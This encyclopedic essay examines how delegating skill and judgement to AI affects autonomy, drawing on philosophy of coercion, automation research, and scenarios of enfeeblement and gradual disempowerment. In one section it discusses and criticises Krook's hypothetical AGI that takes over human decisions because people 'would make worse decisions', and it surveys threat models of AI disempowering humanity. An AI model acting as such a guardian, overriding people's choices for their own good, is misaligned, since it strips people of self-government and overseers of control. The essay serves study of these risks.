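# Human autonomy and the delegation of judgement and skill to AI systems

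## What people hand over when they delegate to a machine

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgements and values, with real options and without domination by others. Delegation means giving a task or decision to another agent, whether or not one can still check the work and take the task back. People have always delegated to each other and to their tools. In the 2020s they began delegating on a large scale to AI systems, above all to chatbots, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to answer almost any question in fluent prose. Someone can now ask the same program for a bus route, a legal letter, a second opinion on a scan and a view on whether to forgive a brother. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this habit threatens autonomy, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they disagree about what autonomy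 is.

### Two accounts of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentic. A person may therefore do what they want and still fall short of autonomy if someone else has shaped their desires.

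In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an account of what makes a desire one's own, based on the observation that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order desire. A person who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has a second-order volition. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his example of two addicts. One wants not to want the drug, but his craving is too strong. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him to act. The unwilling addict lacks free will because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by. Another of Frankfurt's points matters for delegation to machines.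 In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he wrote that a person can also feel the lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his wishes "is not his own doing but only a happy chance".

Later philosophers took Frankfurt's view as a model of autonomy, in which a person governs herself when she acts on motives she endorses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that in a strict version of the model, it does not matter where the endorsement came from or how well informed it is, so an addict with no objection to his addiction is autonomous. Critics reply with the case of a woman whose education took away her ability to question her own attitudes. They argue that her "programmers" would be governing her, however content she was. Rival accounts therefore require that a person be able to respond to reasons, or to revise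 her motives by her own reasoning. Someone who is glad to let a chatbot run his life passes Frankfurt's test, but he would have to be able to notice when the advice went bad and change course to pass the others.

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, looked beyond a person's psychology to his circumstances. As Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains, Raz thought of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life" and set three conditions for becoming one:

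- adequate mental abilities, meaning rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness
- an adequate range of options
- independence from coercion and manipulation by others

Two characters illustrate the condition about options. Both make choices all day, but neither is autonomous, because the Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing except how to stay alive.

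Some options exist only because a society maintains them. In Burra's example, anyone can design buildings, but being an architect requires institutions that recognise architects. So a person can lose options without anyone threatening them. If hospitals stopped training people to read scans, students could no longer choose that career, and a patient who wanted a human reading would have nobody to ask.

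Raz's demand for independence is harder to apply to AI. He holds that coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's, and that manipulation does so even when it removes no options. Suppose a chatbot nudges its users towards some opinion because of an accident in its training that nobody intended. On a strict reading, no one's will has overridden theirs, yet they end up with the same opinion as if someone had manipulated them. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that interference by other people, as opposed to natural obstacles, affects the value of a person's options less than philosophers commonly maintain. If he is right, the fact that nobody intended the nudge is little reassurance.

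### Skill, judgement and meaning-making

Graham, a hypothetical sixty-year-old, first uses the AI assistant on his phone to find his way to a hospital across an unfamiliar city. The question has a correct answer, or something close to one, and he will know within the hour whether the route was any good. He has handed over way-finding, a skill he could exercise himself with a paper map and more time.

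At the hospital a surgeon tells Graham that he has a slow-growing prostate cancer. He can have an operation, which may leave him incontinent, or regular monitoring, which leaves the tumour in place. Graham asks the assistant which to choose. It can produce the survival figures faster than he can, and probably more accurately, but the figures do not settle how to weigh the risk of incontinence against the worry of living with a tumour. That requires judgement, which is deciding what to believe or do where no rule settles the matter. Graham also exercises judgement if he decides that he does not yet know enough and waits until he has seen a second surgeon.

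A year later he asks the assistant whether to leave his wife. Facts still help, about money and housing for instance. But what Graham wants from the rest of his life may not be sitting in his head in finished form, waiting for someone to read it off. He has to work out what matters to him, put it into words and commit himself to it, and those three activities together are meaning-making. There is a reason to doubt that a better-informed adviser could simply do this for him. Wall borrows from Robert Nozick the idea of "creative pluralism", on which the good things in life have no single correct ranking, and a person expresses his individuality in the particular way he combines them. If so, part of the answer does not exist until Graham gives it. (Wall assumes the idea and does not argue for it, and someone who thinks that there is a fact about which life would go best for Graham will see the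 marriage as a harder version of the treatment.)

Graham can hand over any of these questions in more than one way. Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid for a mental task while staying in charge of the result. Graham offloads if he has the assistant lay out the two treatments side by side, checks the figures with the surgeon and then decides. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. The term comes from the researchers Shaw and Nave, who have tested for this behaviour in experiments. Graham surrenders if he reads "monitoring is the better option for you", feels relieved and tells the surgeon he has decided.

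Deskilling, which takes longer, is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire one, because a machine does the work. It shows up in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does without the machine. For example, when Graham's battery dies, he cannot get home by a road he has driven forty times. He may never have surrendered his judgement, since he may have looked over every route and found it sensible. If he surrenders his judgement once over the treatment, he loses no skill, because he never had any skill at choosing cancer treatments.

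### Why delegation as such is ordinary

Graham relied on other people long before he had a chatbot. He cannot read his own biopsy, he did not survey the roads on his map, and he would use a calculator for his pension. Under all the accounts above, he can rely on such help and still be autonomous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, an agent has to treat her own judgement about how to act as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's advice. Choosing a good doctor and then following the doctor's advice is a way of running one's life, and if autonomy ruled that out, nobody would ever have been autonomous.

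Delegation of this kind has built-in limits, though. The calculator does sums but plays no part in decisions about the marriage. Graham can ask a second surgeon to check the first, and he can walk out. A problem arises when someone delegates so much that he stops deciding. Wall notes that "an autonomous life" can mean either a life in which a person keeps making her own decisions about how to live or merely one that she autonomously chose at the outset. His example comes from John Stuart Mill, who believed that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely and also that those marriages enslaved them. On that account, the women autonomously chose their lives, but those lives were not autonomous in the first sense. Someone who freely decided to let an assistant make all his choices from then on would be in a similar position. Wall does not conclude that people should keep every option open.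 Binding oneself, as in an ordinary marriage, is one of the main ways of living on one's own terms, provided the commitment leaves enough to decide afterwards.

Chatbots also invite a kind of trust that a map does not. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people judge and act on these systems' suggestions much as they would a human's, treating the system as a friend or "a trusted expert". Graham trusts his surgeon because she has a medical degree and a licence and can be sued, but he may trust the assistant largely because it writes well.

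### Comfort, force and the idle operator

People worried about giving too much to machines long before AI. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living underground, each alone in an identical room with buttons for food, music, baths and conversation. Vashti, a lecturer, is content there. When her son Kuno asks her to visit him in person, the sight of the tunnel outside her door fills her with "the terrors of direct experience". On the way to her airship, a man drops his copy of the Machine's manual. At home the floor would have lifted it back to him, but here he leaves it and feels his arm to see how the muscles have failed. Kuno finds his own way to the surface, and the ruling Committee threatens him with Homelessness, which means death by exposure to the outer air. The Committee hardly needs the threat, because Vashti is already ashamed of having borne such a son, and almost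 nobody objects when the abolition of respirators ends visits to the surface. In the ending, reprinted in HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (10)*, the Machine breaks down and the unfamiliar silence alone kills many thousands of people.

Forster's story contains both force and comfort, and two later novels have come to stand for one each. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the Party rules by surveillance, fear and torture. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the World State conditions people from before birth to like their assigned work and rank, and hands out a drug for whatever unhappiness remains. The critic Neil Postman made the contrast famous in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), arguing that Huxley had been the better prophet. The contrast is not complete, since Huxley's rulers exile their misfits to islands and Orwell's hero, Winston Smith, ends the book loving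 Big Brother. By then he seems to want what he wants to want, as Huxley's citizens do all along, so they all largely pass Frankfurt's test but fail Raz's, because someone has manipulated them.

People can also be drawn to comfort without a World State like the one in Brave New World. Wall calls some options "enticing", meaning that people tend to take them once they are available. His extreme case is the song of the Sirens, which no sailor could resist. An enticing option gives a person more choice but can make it harder for him to live as he had planned.

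The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a related worry about industrial control rooms. In the early 1980s, engineers were automating process control and leaving a human operator to watch the system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that this arrangement erodes the skill it relies on. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new output level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. That operator will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

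Knowledge also depends on practice, since people retrieve most easily what they use often and build up a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. And if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, she argued, the human has no good basis for overruling it, so "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

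Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies and does not measure how fast skill decays or in whom. Its influence has lasted even so, and Strauch's much later paper, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits her with foreseeing problems that went on to cause accidents. Her remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on human training, because operators so rarely have to step in. Her argument applies more to Graham's surgeon than to Graham, who was never going to supervise anyone's diagnosis. Extended from one control room to a whole civilisation, it comes close to what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement.

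### How the International AI Safety Report defines the risk

By 2026, human autonomy had its own section in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries. There, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with two sides, authenticity and agency. Authenticity is having values and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. Authenticity keeps Frankfurt's concern but adds a condition about manipulation that he did not impose, while agency and competence largely correspond to Raz's options and mental abilities.

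They define cognitive offloading more broadly than the sense given above, as delegating mental tasks in a way that reduces one's own engagement "and therefore ability to act with autonomy". By that definition, Graham necessarily lost some autonomy when he had his treatments laid out side by side, whereas under the narrower sense, we would need evidence to tell whether he did.

The findings Bengio and colleagues collect are mostly about competence. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by six percentage points three months after AI support arrived (Bengio and colleagues give this less exactly as 6%). In a survey of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical-thinking habits. However, the participants rated themselves, and a correlation cannot show whether the tools weakened the habits or people with weaker habits used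 the tools more. An experiment with 2,784 participants looked at automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. People labelling data were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Random assignment makes this firmer evidence about effort than the survey is about critical thinking, but the experiment covered one task and did not show any lasting change in the participants.

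Researchers have less evidence about authenticity. One study found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. But a decision about a marriage has no correct answer to score people against, as tumours and data labels do, so an experimenter would have trouble saying what to measure to find out whether Graham's conclusion was really his own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings between humans and AI.

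They call the research on AI use, offloading and critical thinking "nascent", and they say that independent researchers have too little access to records of how people use these systems. Few studies last long enough to distinguish a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a permanent change. They consider it "highly speculative" that many small losses of individual autonomy could add up and weaken whole institutions, and they add that nobody yet has methods for detecting such an effect. Their survey covers work published before December 2025.

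## When giving up judgement is forced and when it is free

Ruth is a hypothetical radiologist at the hospital where Graham had his biopsy. For twenty years she read every scan herself. Now she approves whatever the hospital's AI system reports without looking at the image. This change could have happened in several ways.

A manager might threaten to report an old mistake of hers to the regulator unless she approves the AI's readings without looking at them. This is coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Or the company that sells the system might show her invented figures on how often it catches her colleagues' errors, until she stops trusting her own eye. This is manipulation, which means getting someone to act by misleading their reasoning or bypassing it.

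Perhaps nobody threatens or deceives Ruth, but insurers pay per scan, rival hospitals use AI to read four times as many scans, and her department will close if it falls behind. She is then under structural pressure, which means that refusing to use AI would do a person or organisation too much harm, even though nobody has issued a threat. Or the system may be right nearly all the time, and Ruth, who is tired, gives up her judgement for convenience because checking the system takes an afternoon and changes nothing.

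She loses the same amount of skill in every version, but they differ in whether anyone has wronged her and in what it would take to give her a real choice again.

### Nozick on threats and offers

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists his conditions in simplified form, and Ruth's manager meets all of them. He aims to stop her from reading scans herself. He tells her that if she carries on, he will do something that makes carrying on less attractive to her. She believes him and stops, partly to avoid what he threatened. If she had defied him, Nozick would call it only attempted coercion, though some later philosophers count the attempt as coercion too.

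An offer can fit much of the same description. A manager who promised Ruth a bonus for using the AI would also make her old way of working less attractive. Nozick distinguished the two by whether refusing leaves a person worse off than some baseline, as it does with a threat but not with an offer. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it could be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug.

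Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick had two baselines in mind, a statistical one (what would normally happen) and a moral one (what ought to happen). They usually match, but Nozick described a case where they differ. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, since the slave would normally be beaten, but a threat by the moral one, since he ought not to be beaten at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which here is the moral one, so the slave faces a threat.

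This works well for robbers and slave owners but less well for employers. Suppose the hospital tells Ruth to use the system or lose her job. Some philosophers include moral illegitimacy in the definition of coercion. On their view, as Kiener reports, "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not. Whether Ruth is coerced then depends on whether approving the system's readings is one of her duties, and she and the hospital disagree about that.

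The statistical baseline seems to avoid the moral question, but by this measure employers' requirements to use AI would gradually stop counting as coercion as they spread, without becoming any easier to refuse. Competent radiologists normally keep their jobs, so the hospital is threatening her. If nearly every hospital required the system ten years later, a radiologist who refused it would expect to be out of work, and the same sentence from the manager would only describe the usual terms of employment.

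Harry Frankfurt also thought Nozick's baseline was unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. In Frankfurt's case of an addict and his supplier, the addict's dependence can turn an offer into a threat. If Ruth could still read scans unaided, the hospital's terms might be one offer among several, but once she has lost that skill, she has to take more or less whatever terms come with the machine.

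David Zimmerman suggested asking whether the person who makes an offer has blocked a better alternative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building boats that would let her leave. Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive. If all the hospitals in Ruth's region had secretly agreed to turn away radiologists who work without AI, their job offers to her would be coercive by Zimmerman's test. The offers would not be coercive if each hospital had adopted the same policy independently to save money, even though Ruth would have the same jobs to choose from.

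On Alan Wertheimer's account, a proposal coerces someone only if refusing it would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. If Ruth is sixty and has a mortgage, she may well have no reasonable choice, but it is much less clear that she has a right to a job reading scans by eye.

According to Kiener, almost all theorists think that coercion requires a person or group to do the coercing, so circumstances alone do not qualify. John Stuart Mill used the word more loosely. He thought that shutting people out of earning a living could control them as effectively as prison, though he was writing about penalties for unpopular opinions. Kiener also describes Garnett's distinction between coercion as a wrong that one person does to another and coercion as a bad condition to be in, when someone's situation is so constrained that she must accept other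 people's dire offers. Structural pressure can be bad for Ruth in this second way even if nobody has wronged her, because it leaves her without the adequate options that Raz required for autonomy. So a critic of AI in hospitals can show that Ruth has lost autonomy without proving that anyone coerced her.

### Whether a free choice can undermine freedom

Ruth still seems free when she delegates for convenience, since she could go back to reading scans tomorrow. But Mill (1859) gave the classic reason to doubt that every voluntary choice deserves protection. In *On Liberty*, he asked why the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. He argued that society ordinarily leaves people's choices alone because a person's choice is evidence that they find it desirable or at least bearable. A man who sells himself uses his liberty once to give up all later use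 of it. His staying is then no evidence of what he wants, because he cannot leave, and Mill concluded that "it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom."

Nozick disagreed, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he believed a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Mill thought his own reasons applied far beyond slavery, although the necessities of life constantly require people to accept some limits on their freedom. He doubted that any agreements, except those about money, should leave people with no liberty at all to withdraw.

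A user can cancel an AI subscription, unlike a slavery contract, so whether Mill's worry applies depends on whether she could cope without it. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, helps with part of this question by distinguishing shallow from deep autonomy. Shallow autonomy is making particular choices that one wants to want to make. Deep autonomy is reflecting on one's desires and values and directing one's life accordingly. A patient who turns his treatment over to a doctor gives up some shallow autonomy, but good health may leave him better able to direct his life. A man who sells himself into slavery uses one shallowly autonomous choice to try to give up his right to deep autonomy. Sneddon argues that he cannot give up this right, because it rests on mental capacities that he still has after signing.

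The distinction does not settle what to think about the gradual loss of judgement. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years has not given up the right to direct their own life, and Sneddon grants that right equally to people who reason well and people who reason badly. But that person may have become worse at directing their life.

Ruth may also have stopped minding. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which are wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. By contrast, he thought that deliberately training oneself to want what is available was compatible with autonomy. If Ruth's hospital abolishes human reading and she later says that she never much enjoyed it, her contentment is weak evidence that the change was good for her.

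Not every such preference is a distortion, however. If Ruth prefers the machine's reading to her own because hers has become worse after five years away from the images, she is right to prefer it. Unlike Elster's fox, who is wrong about the grapes, she sees her situation accurately. If she should regret anything, it is having spent those five years away.

People can lose an option through a series of sensible choices. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. Travellers preferred cars, buses and planes in good weather and wanted the train mainly when snow closed the roads or the airport. Each choice was reasonable, but the railway lost money and closed, and nobody got to vote on whether to keep a train for the winter. Similarly, a patient who takes the quicker AI reading of a scan is choosing sensibly, but if nearly everyone does so, the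 option of a reading by a human radiologist could disappear.

Irreversibility makes such outcomes worse, but it is not a fault in itself. Graham cannot undo an operation on his prostate, and people cannot undo having children. Those decisions rule out some options but leave the person free to make other choices later. The slavery contract takes away the power to make later decisions of every kind. Permanently giving up one skill is usually closer to the operation, while losing the general ability to weigh reasons or notice bad advice would be closer to the contract.

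### The charge of paternalism

A defender of delegation can reply that it is disrespectful to worry about people in this way. If Ruth is a competent adult who knows what she is doing, respecting her autonomy means respecting her decision to let the machine read the scans. Stopping her for her own good would be paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* analyses as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes they will be better off. Kantians often reject paternalism absolutely, arguing that it treats people as means to their own good and fails to respect them as rational agents.

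In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) made a distinction directly relevant to the argument from slavery, between freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the results. Forbidding someone to give up a skill might increase her freedom by leaving her with more options later, but it would still take the decision out of her hands. Arneson later changed his view, and in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* he concluded that what he considered the best arguments against overriding people's voluntary choices for their own good all fail.

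Soft paternalism is a milder position between these two. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. Applied to AI, this supports telling people that they may lose a skill, and perhaps making them try working without the system before they commit to it, but it does not support a ban. But nobody can yet tell Ruth with much confidence how fast her eye will decline or whether practice would restore it, so even a careful warning would leave her partly guessing.

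The charge of paternalism is most convincing when an informed adult hands over something that affects only herself. It is weaker against many measures that people might actually propose. A rule that radiologists must keep up their unaided skills would mainly protect patients, and Mill allowed society to restrict people to prevent harm to others. Public funding for training human radiologists would keep an option open without forbidding anything. If Ruth gave up reading scans because her department would otherwise have closed, a rule that bound all hospitals equally might restore a choice she had lost to competition. These arguments do not justify stopping Graham from asking an assistant about his marriage.

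### Drift into dependence

The best-known argument that people could lose control without either surrendering it or having it taken comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995), in September 1995 under the pseudonym FC. The manifesto attacked industrial technology in general, but one passage on intelligent machines reached a much wider audience through Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

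In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled being troubled by the passage when he read it in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, before he turned the page and saw that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the crimes "criminally insane" but still found some merit in the reasoning.

The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. Kaczynski thought that people might then "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept every decision the machines made. He did not predict that people would knowingly hand over power or that machines would seize it. People would let machines decide more and more because the results were better, while society grew too complicated for people to make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then, switching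 the machines off "would amount to suicide". He also described a second possibility, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else becomes superfluous.

This kind of drift begins as convenience and ends as structural pressure, and at no point could a person have said that somebody was forcing her. The idea also appears outside Kaczynski's writing. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) has a section called "Technological Drift", and Talbott (1995) wrote in *The Future Does Not Compute* that he feared "the computer's gentle reason" more than anything else in technology.

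Two steps in Kaczynski's argument need more support than he gave them. The first is the move from depending on a system to accepting all its decisions. A modern city cannot switch off its electricity supply, but its residents can still replace the management, change the prices and shut down a dangerous power station, because some people understand the system well enough to change it. This step therefore holds only if the decisions would become too complicated for anyone to follow, even with other machines to help check them. The second is the premise that machines' decisions bring better results. That makes sense for finding tumours, but it is much less clear for questions on which people disagree about what counts as better, such as Graham's marriage, and there people would have less reason to drift into dependence.

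Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots, but people often say the same about delegation. This is only partly reassuring because, as Elster's work suggests, people also get used to things that are bad for them.

### A guardian for the whole species

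In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost all tasks, that sincerely acts in humanity's best interests. People consult it because it decides better than they do. Their own ability to decide then withers, and institutions come to resist human decisions as slow and inferior. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a judge finds someone unable to manage her own affairs and appoints a guardian to do it. Humanity would face a catch-22 in which it must either insist on deciding and live worse, or live better under a guardian.

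Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears. From 2008 to 2021, her father controlled her money, her work, her daily schedule and even whether she could marry. Krook also cites a study of insurance claims, which found that Waymo's driverless cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. He grants that this looks like a good reason to stop driving. He then imagines a car with such strict safety rules that it will not take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night.

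The comparison with conservatorship is weaker than it looks. Krook notes that courts treat conservatorship as a last resort, for people who cannot protect their own interests. They do not appoint a guardian for someone just because a relative is better with money. Yet Krook argues that an AI would be justified in taking over because people "would make worse decisions", which replaces a test of incapacity with a comparison of skill. By that standard, every expert would have a claim to run the lives of the less expert. The comparison with conservatorship would be stronger if people who let machines decide everything eventually became unable to look after themselves. Deskilling might have that effect, but the studies Krook cites on students and office workers come nowhere near showing that the loss would go that far.

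Spears's case also suggests a different lesson from the one he draws. Her fans objected largely because the law treated her as unable to run her life while she was touring and performing complicated shows. She could also ask a judge at a court hearing to end that arrangement, while people who had drifted into dependence would have no such hearing.

Krook argues that anyone who felt happy under such a guardian would not really be happy. He cites defenders of American slavery who described enslaved people as content, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's testimony shows that observers mistook suffering for contentment, but not that a person who feels no distress, and whom nobody beats or sells, must be secretly miserable. To show that this person has still lost something, Krook would need to argue that self-government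 matters apart from how life feels. Instead, he assumes from the outset that no reward can compensate for losing autonomy. People who gladly give up a little autonomy every day, for safety or for time with their children, evidently think some rewards can compensate for the loss.

### Telling the routes apart

In practice the routes overlap. For example, a vendor can exaggerate the merits of a convenient system to a hospital that is short of money. Four questions help to separate the routes, and in Ruth's case the answer to more than one may be yes.

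| Route | Question to ask about Ruth | What would give her a choice again |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | If she refuses, will someone make her worse off than she is entitled to be? | Removing the threat |
| Manipulation | Would she decide differently if she knew exactly how the system and its sellers were influencing her? | Telling her, and correcting what misled her |
| Structural pressure | If nobody punished her for refusing, would refusing still cost more than she could reasonably bear? | Changing the costs, usually for all competitors at once |
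| Convenience | If working unaided cost her no money and no career, would she still use the system? | Nothing, as long as she can still go back |

The coercion question depends on what Ruth is entitled to, so people who disagree about an employer's rights will answer it differently. They can still agree about structural pressure, which depends only on how much she stands to lose. The manipulation question covers accidental bias in a system as well as deliberate deceit.

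The condition attached to convenience needs repeated checking, which a hospital could do. Twice a year, Ruth could read a batch of old scans without the system, and the hospital could compare her results with her earlier ones. It could also ask whether any department nearby would still employ someone who worked without it. In her first year with the system, she might score as well as ever and have three such departments to choose from. If by the sixth year she misses tumours she used to catch and the last of those departments has closed, she is under structural pressure, even though she still says, truthfully, that she likes the system.

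## Scenarios and models of a society that hands over its decisions

If Ruth can no longer read a scan unaided, her patients can still get a human reading as long as radiologists elsewhere keep their skills. Some AI researchers have asked what would happen if people in nearly every occupation lost their skills or their roles at about the same time. Because no such society exists to study, they rely on scenarios, which trace a plausible chain of causes, and on mathematical models, which show what follows from assumptions about how certain quantities affect each other.

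### Enfeeblement

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell warned of enfeeblement, his term for humanity losing the knowledge and ability to run its own civilisation because machines run it. He explained in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, that each generation has to learn almost everything from the one before. Children who grew up alone in the woods might learn to survive, but they would not speak, let alone study physics. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion years in total learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for each person who has ever lived.

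He argues that people made this effort because they had to, and that the grades and Nobel Prizes that reward learning exist mostly because societies needed competent people. He thinks that once machines do the work, this culture might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it". He points to *The Machine Stops*, whose characters do little except give lectures and listen to them.

Russell may underrate people's other reasons for learning. Millions of people still study chess, decades after computers became better at it than any human. But chess is fun, and few people would spend years learning to run a sewage works if a machine already ran it well.

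His remedy is to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, including the preference not to become helpless. Such a machine would sometimes refuse to help, just as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. A company selling such a machine would have to compete with companies whose machines always helped.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes enfeeblement in a classification of ways that AI could lead to human extinction. Enfeeblement means that people become physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI. It is type 2c, one of the "Tier 2" risks, which are social conditions that make "Tier 1" risks more likely. Tier 1 risks are events in which an AI system that humanity cannot stop, and that is incompatible with human survival, comes into use.

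Critch and Krueger worried in particular that weakened people would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from more capable generations. For example, officials who had never assessed a powerful AI system might approve one that their predecessors would have stopped. People might also mishandle nuclear or biological weapons, so a society could destroy itself even if all its machines followed instructions.

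However, small groups of specialists look after the most dangerous technologies, so it matters most that they still get proper training. A country could become worse at arithmetic without its reactor engineers becoming worse at running reactors. Critch and Krueger wanted societies to track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, so that someone would notice a general decline. They did not try to estimate how likely such a decline was.

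### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that would exist even if people stayed as capable as they are now. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI replaces human participation in them. (Situational disempowerment, by contrast, concerns one person's beliefs, values and actions in a particular situation.)

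Their argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. Part of the reason is that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underestimate how much this need matters, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people. They apply the argument to three systems:

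- **The economy.** In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Businesses make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to make things for people.
- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. "Rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can afford to pay less attention to them.
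- **Culture.** Stories, customs and ideologies have always needed people to repeat them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced most of the culture and also made up much of the audience, an idea could spread without doing people any good.

A society could hand over its decisions without anyone planning it. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to one that did not, and a country that relied on human officers would fear a rival with faster machines. Companies and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, leaving fewer skilled people and making AI more necessary. Of the four routes, structural pressure accounts for most of this, and convenience adds to it.

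Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, moves the problem elsewhere. Citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use lobbying and advertising to weaken whatever rules remained.

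### A ministry that automates its casework

Suppose Graham's operation has left him unable to work, and he applies to a ministry that pays disability benefits. At first the ministry's 5,000 caseworkers decide every claim, and each claim takes about three months. Then the ministry buys an AI system that drafts the decisions for caseworkers to check. Claims now take a day, and the drafts contain fewer mistakes than the caseworkers' own decisions had. The finance ministry asks why it is still paying 5,000 people to approve the drafts.

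Over the next few years, the ministry lets the system decide simple claims alone, and then most of the others. The ministry stops hiring trainees because their jobs would soon disappear. After fifteen years, 200 caseworkers remain to hear appeals, and most are close to retirement. Graham has benefited so far because he gets his money on time.

A new minister then wants to save money by quietly interpreting the rules more harshly. In the old ministry, she would have needed thousands of caseworkers to cooperate. Some would have objected, some would have found reasons to approve the worst cases, and one would probably have told a newspaper. The AI system applies the new interpretation overnight. It is following its instructions correctly, but the ministry no longer has enough people whose refusal would matter.

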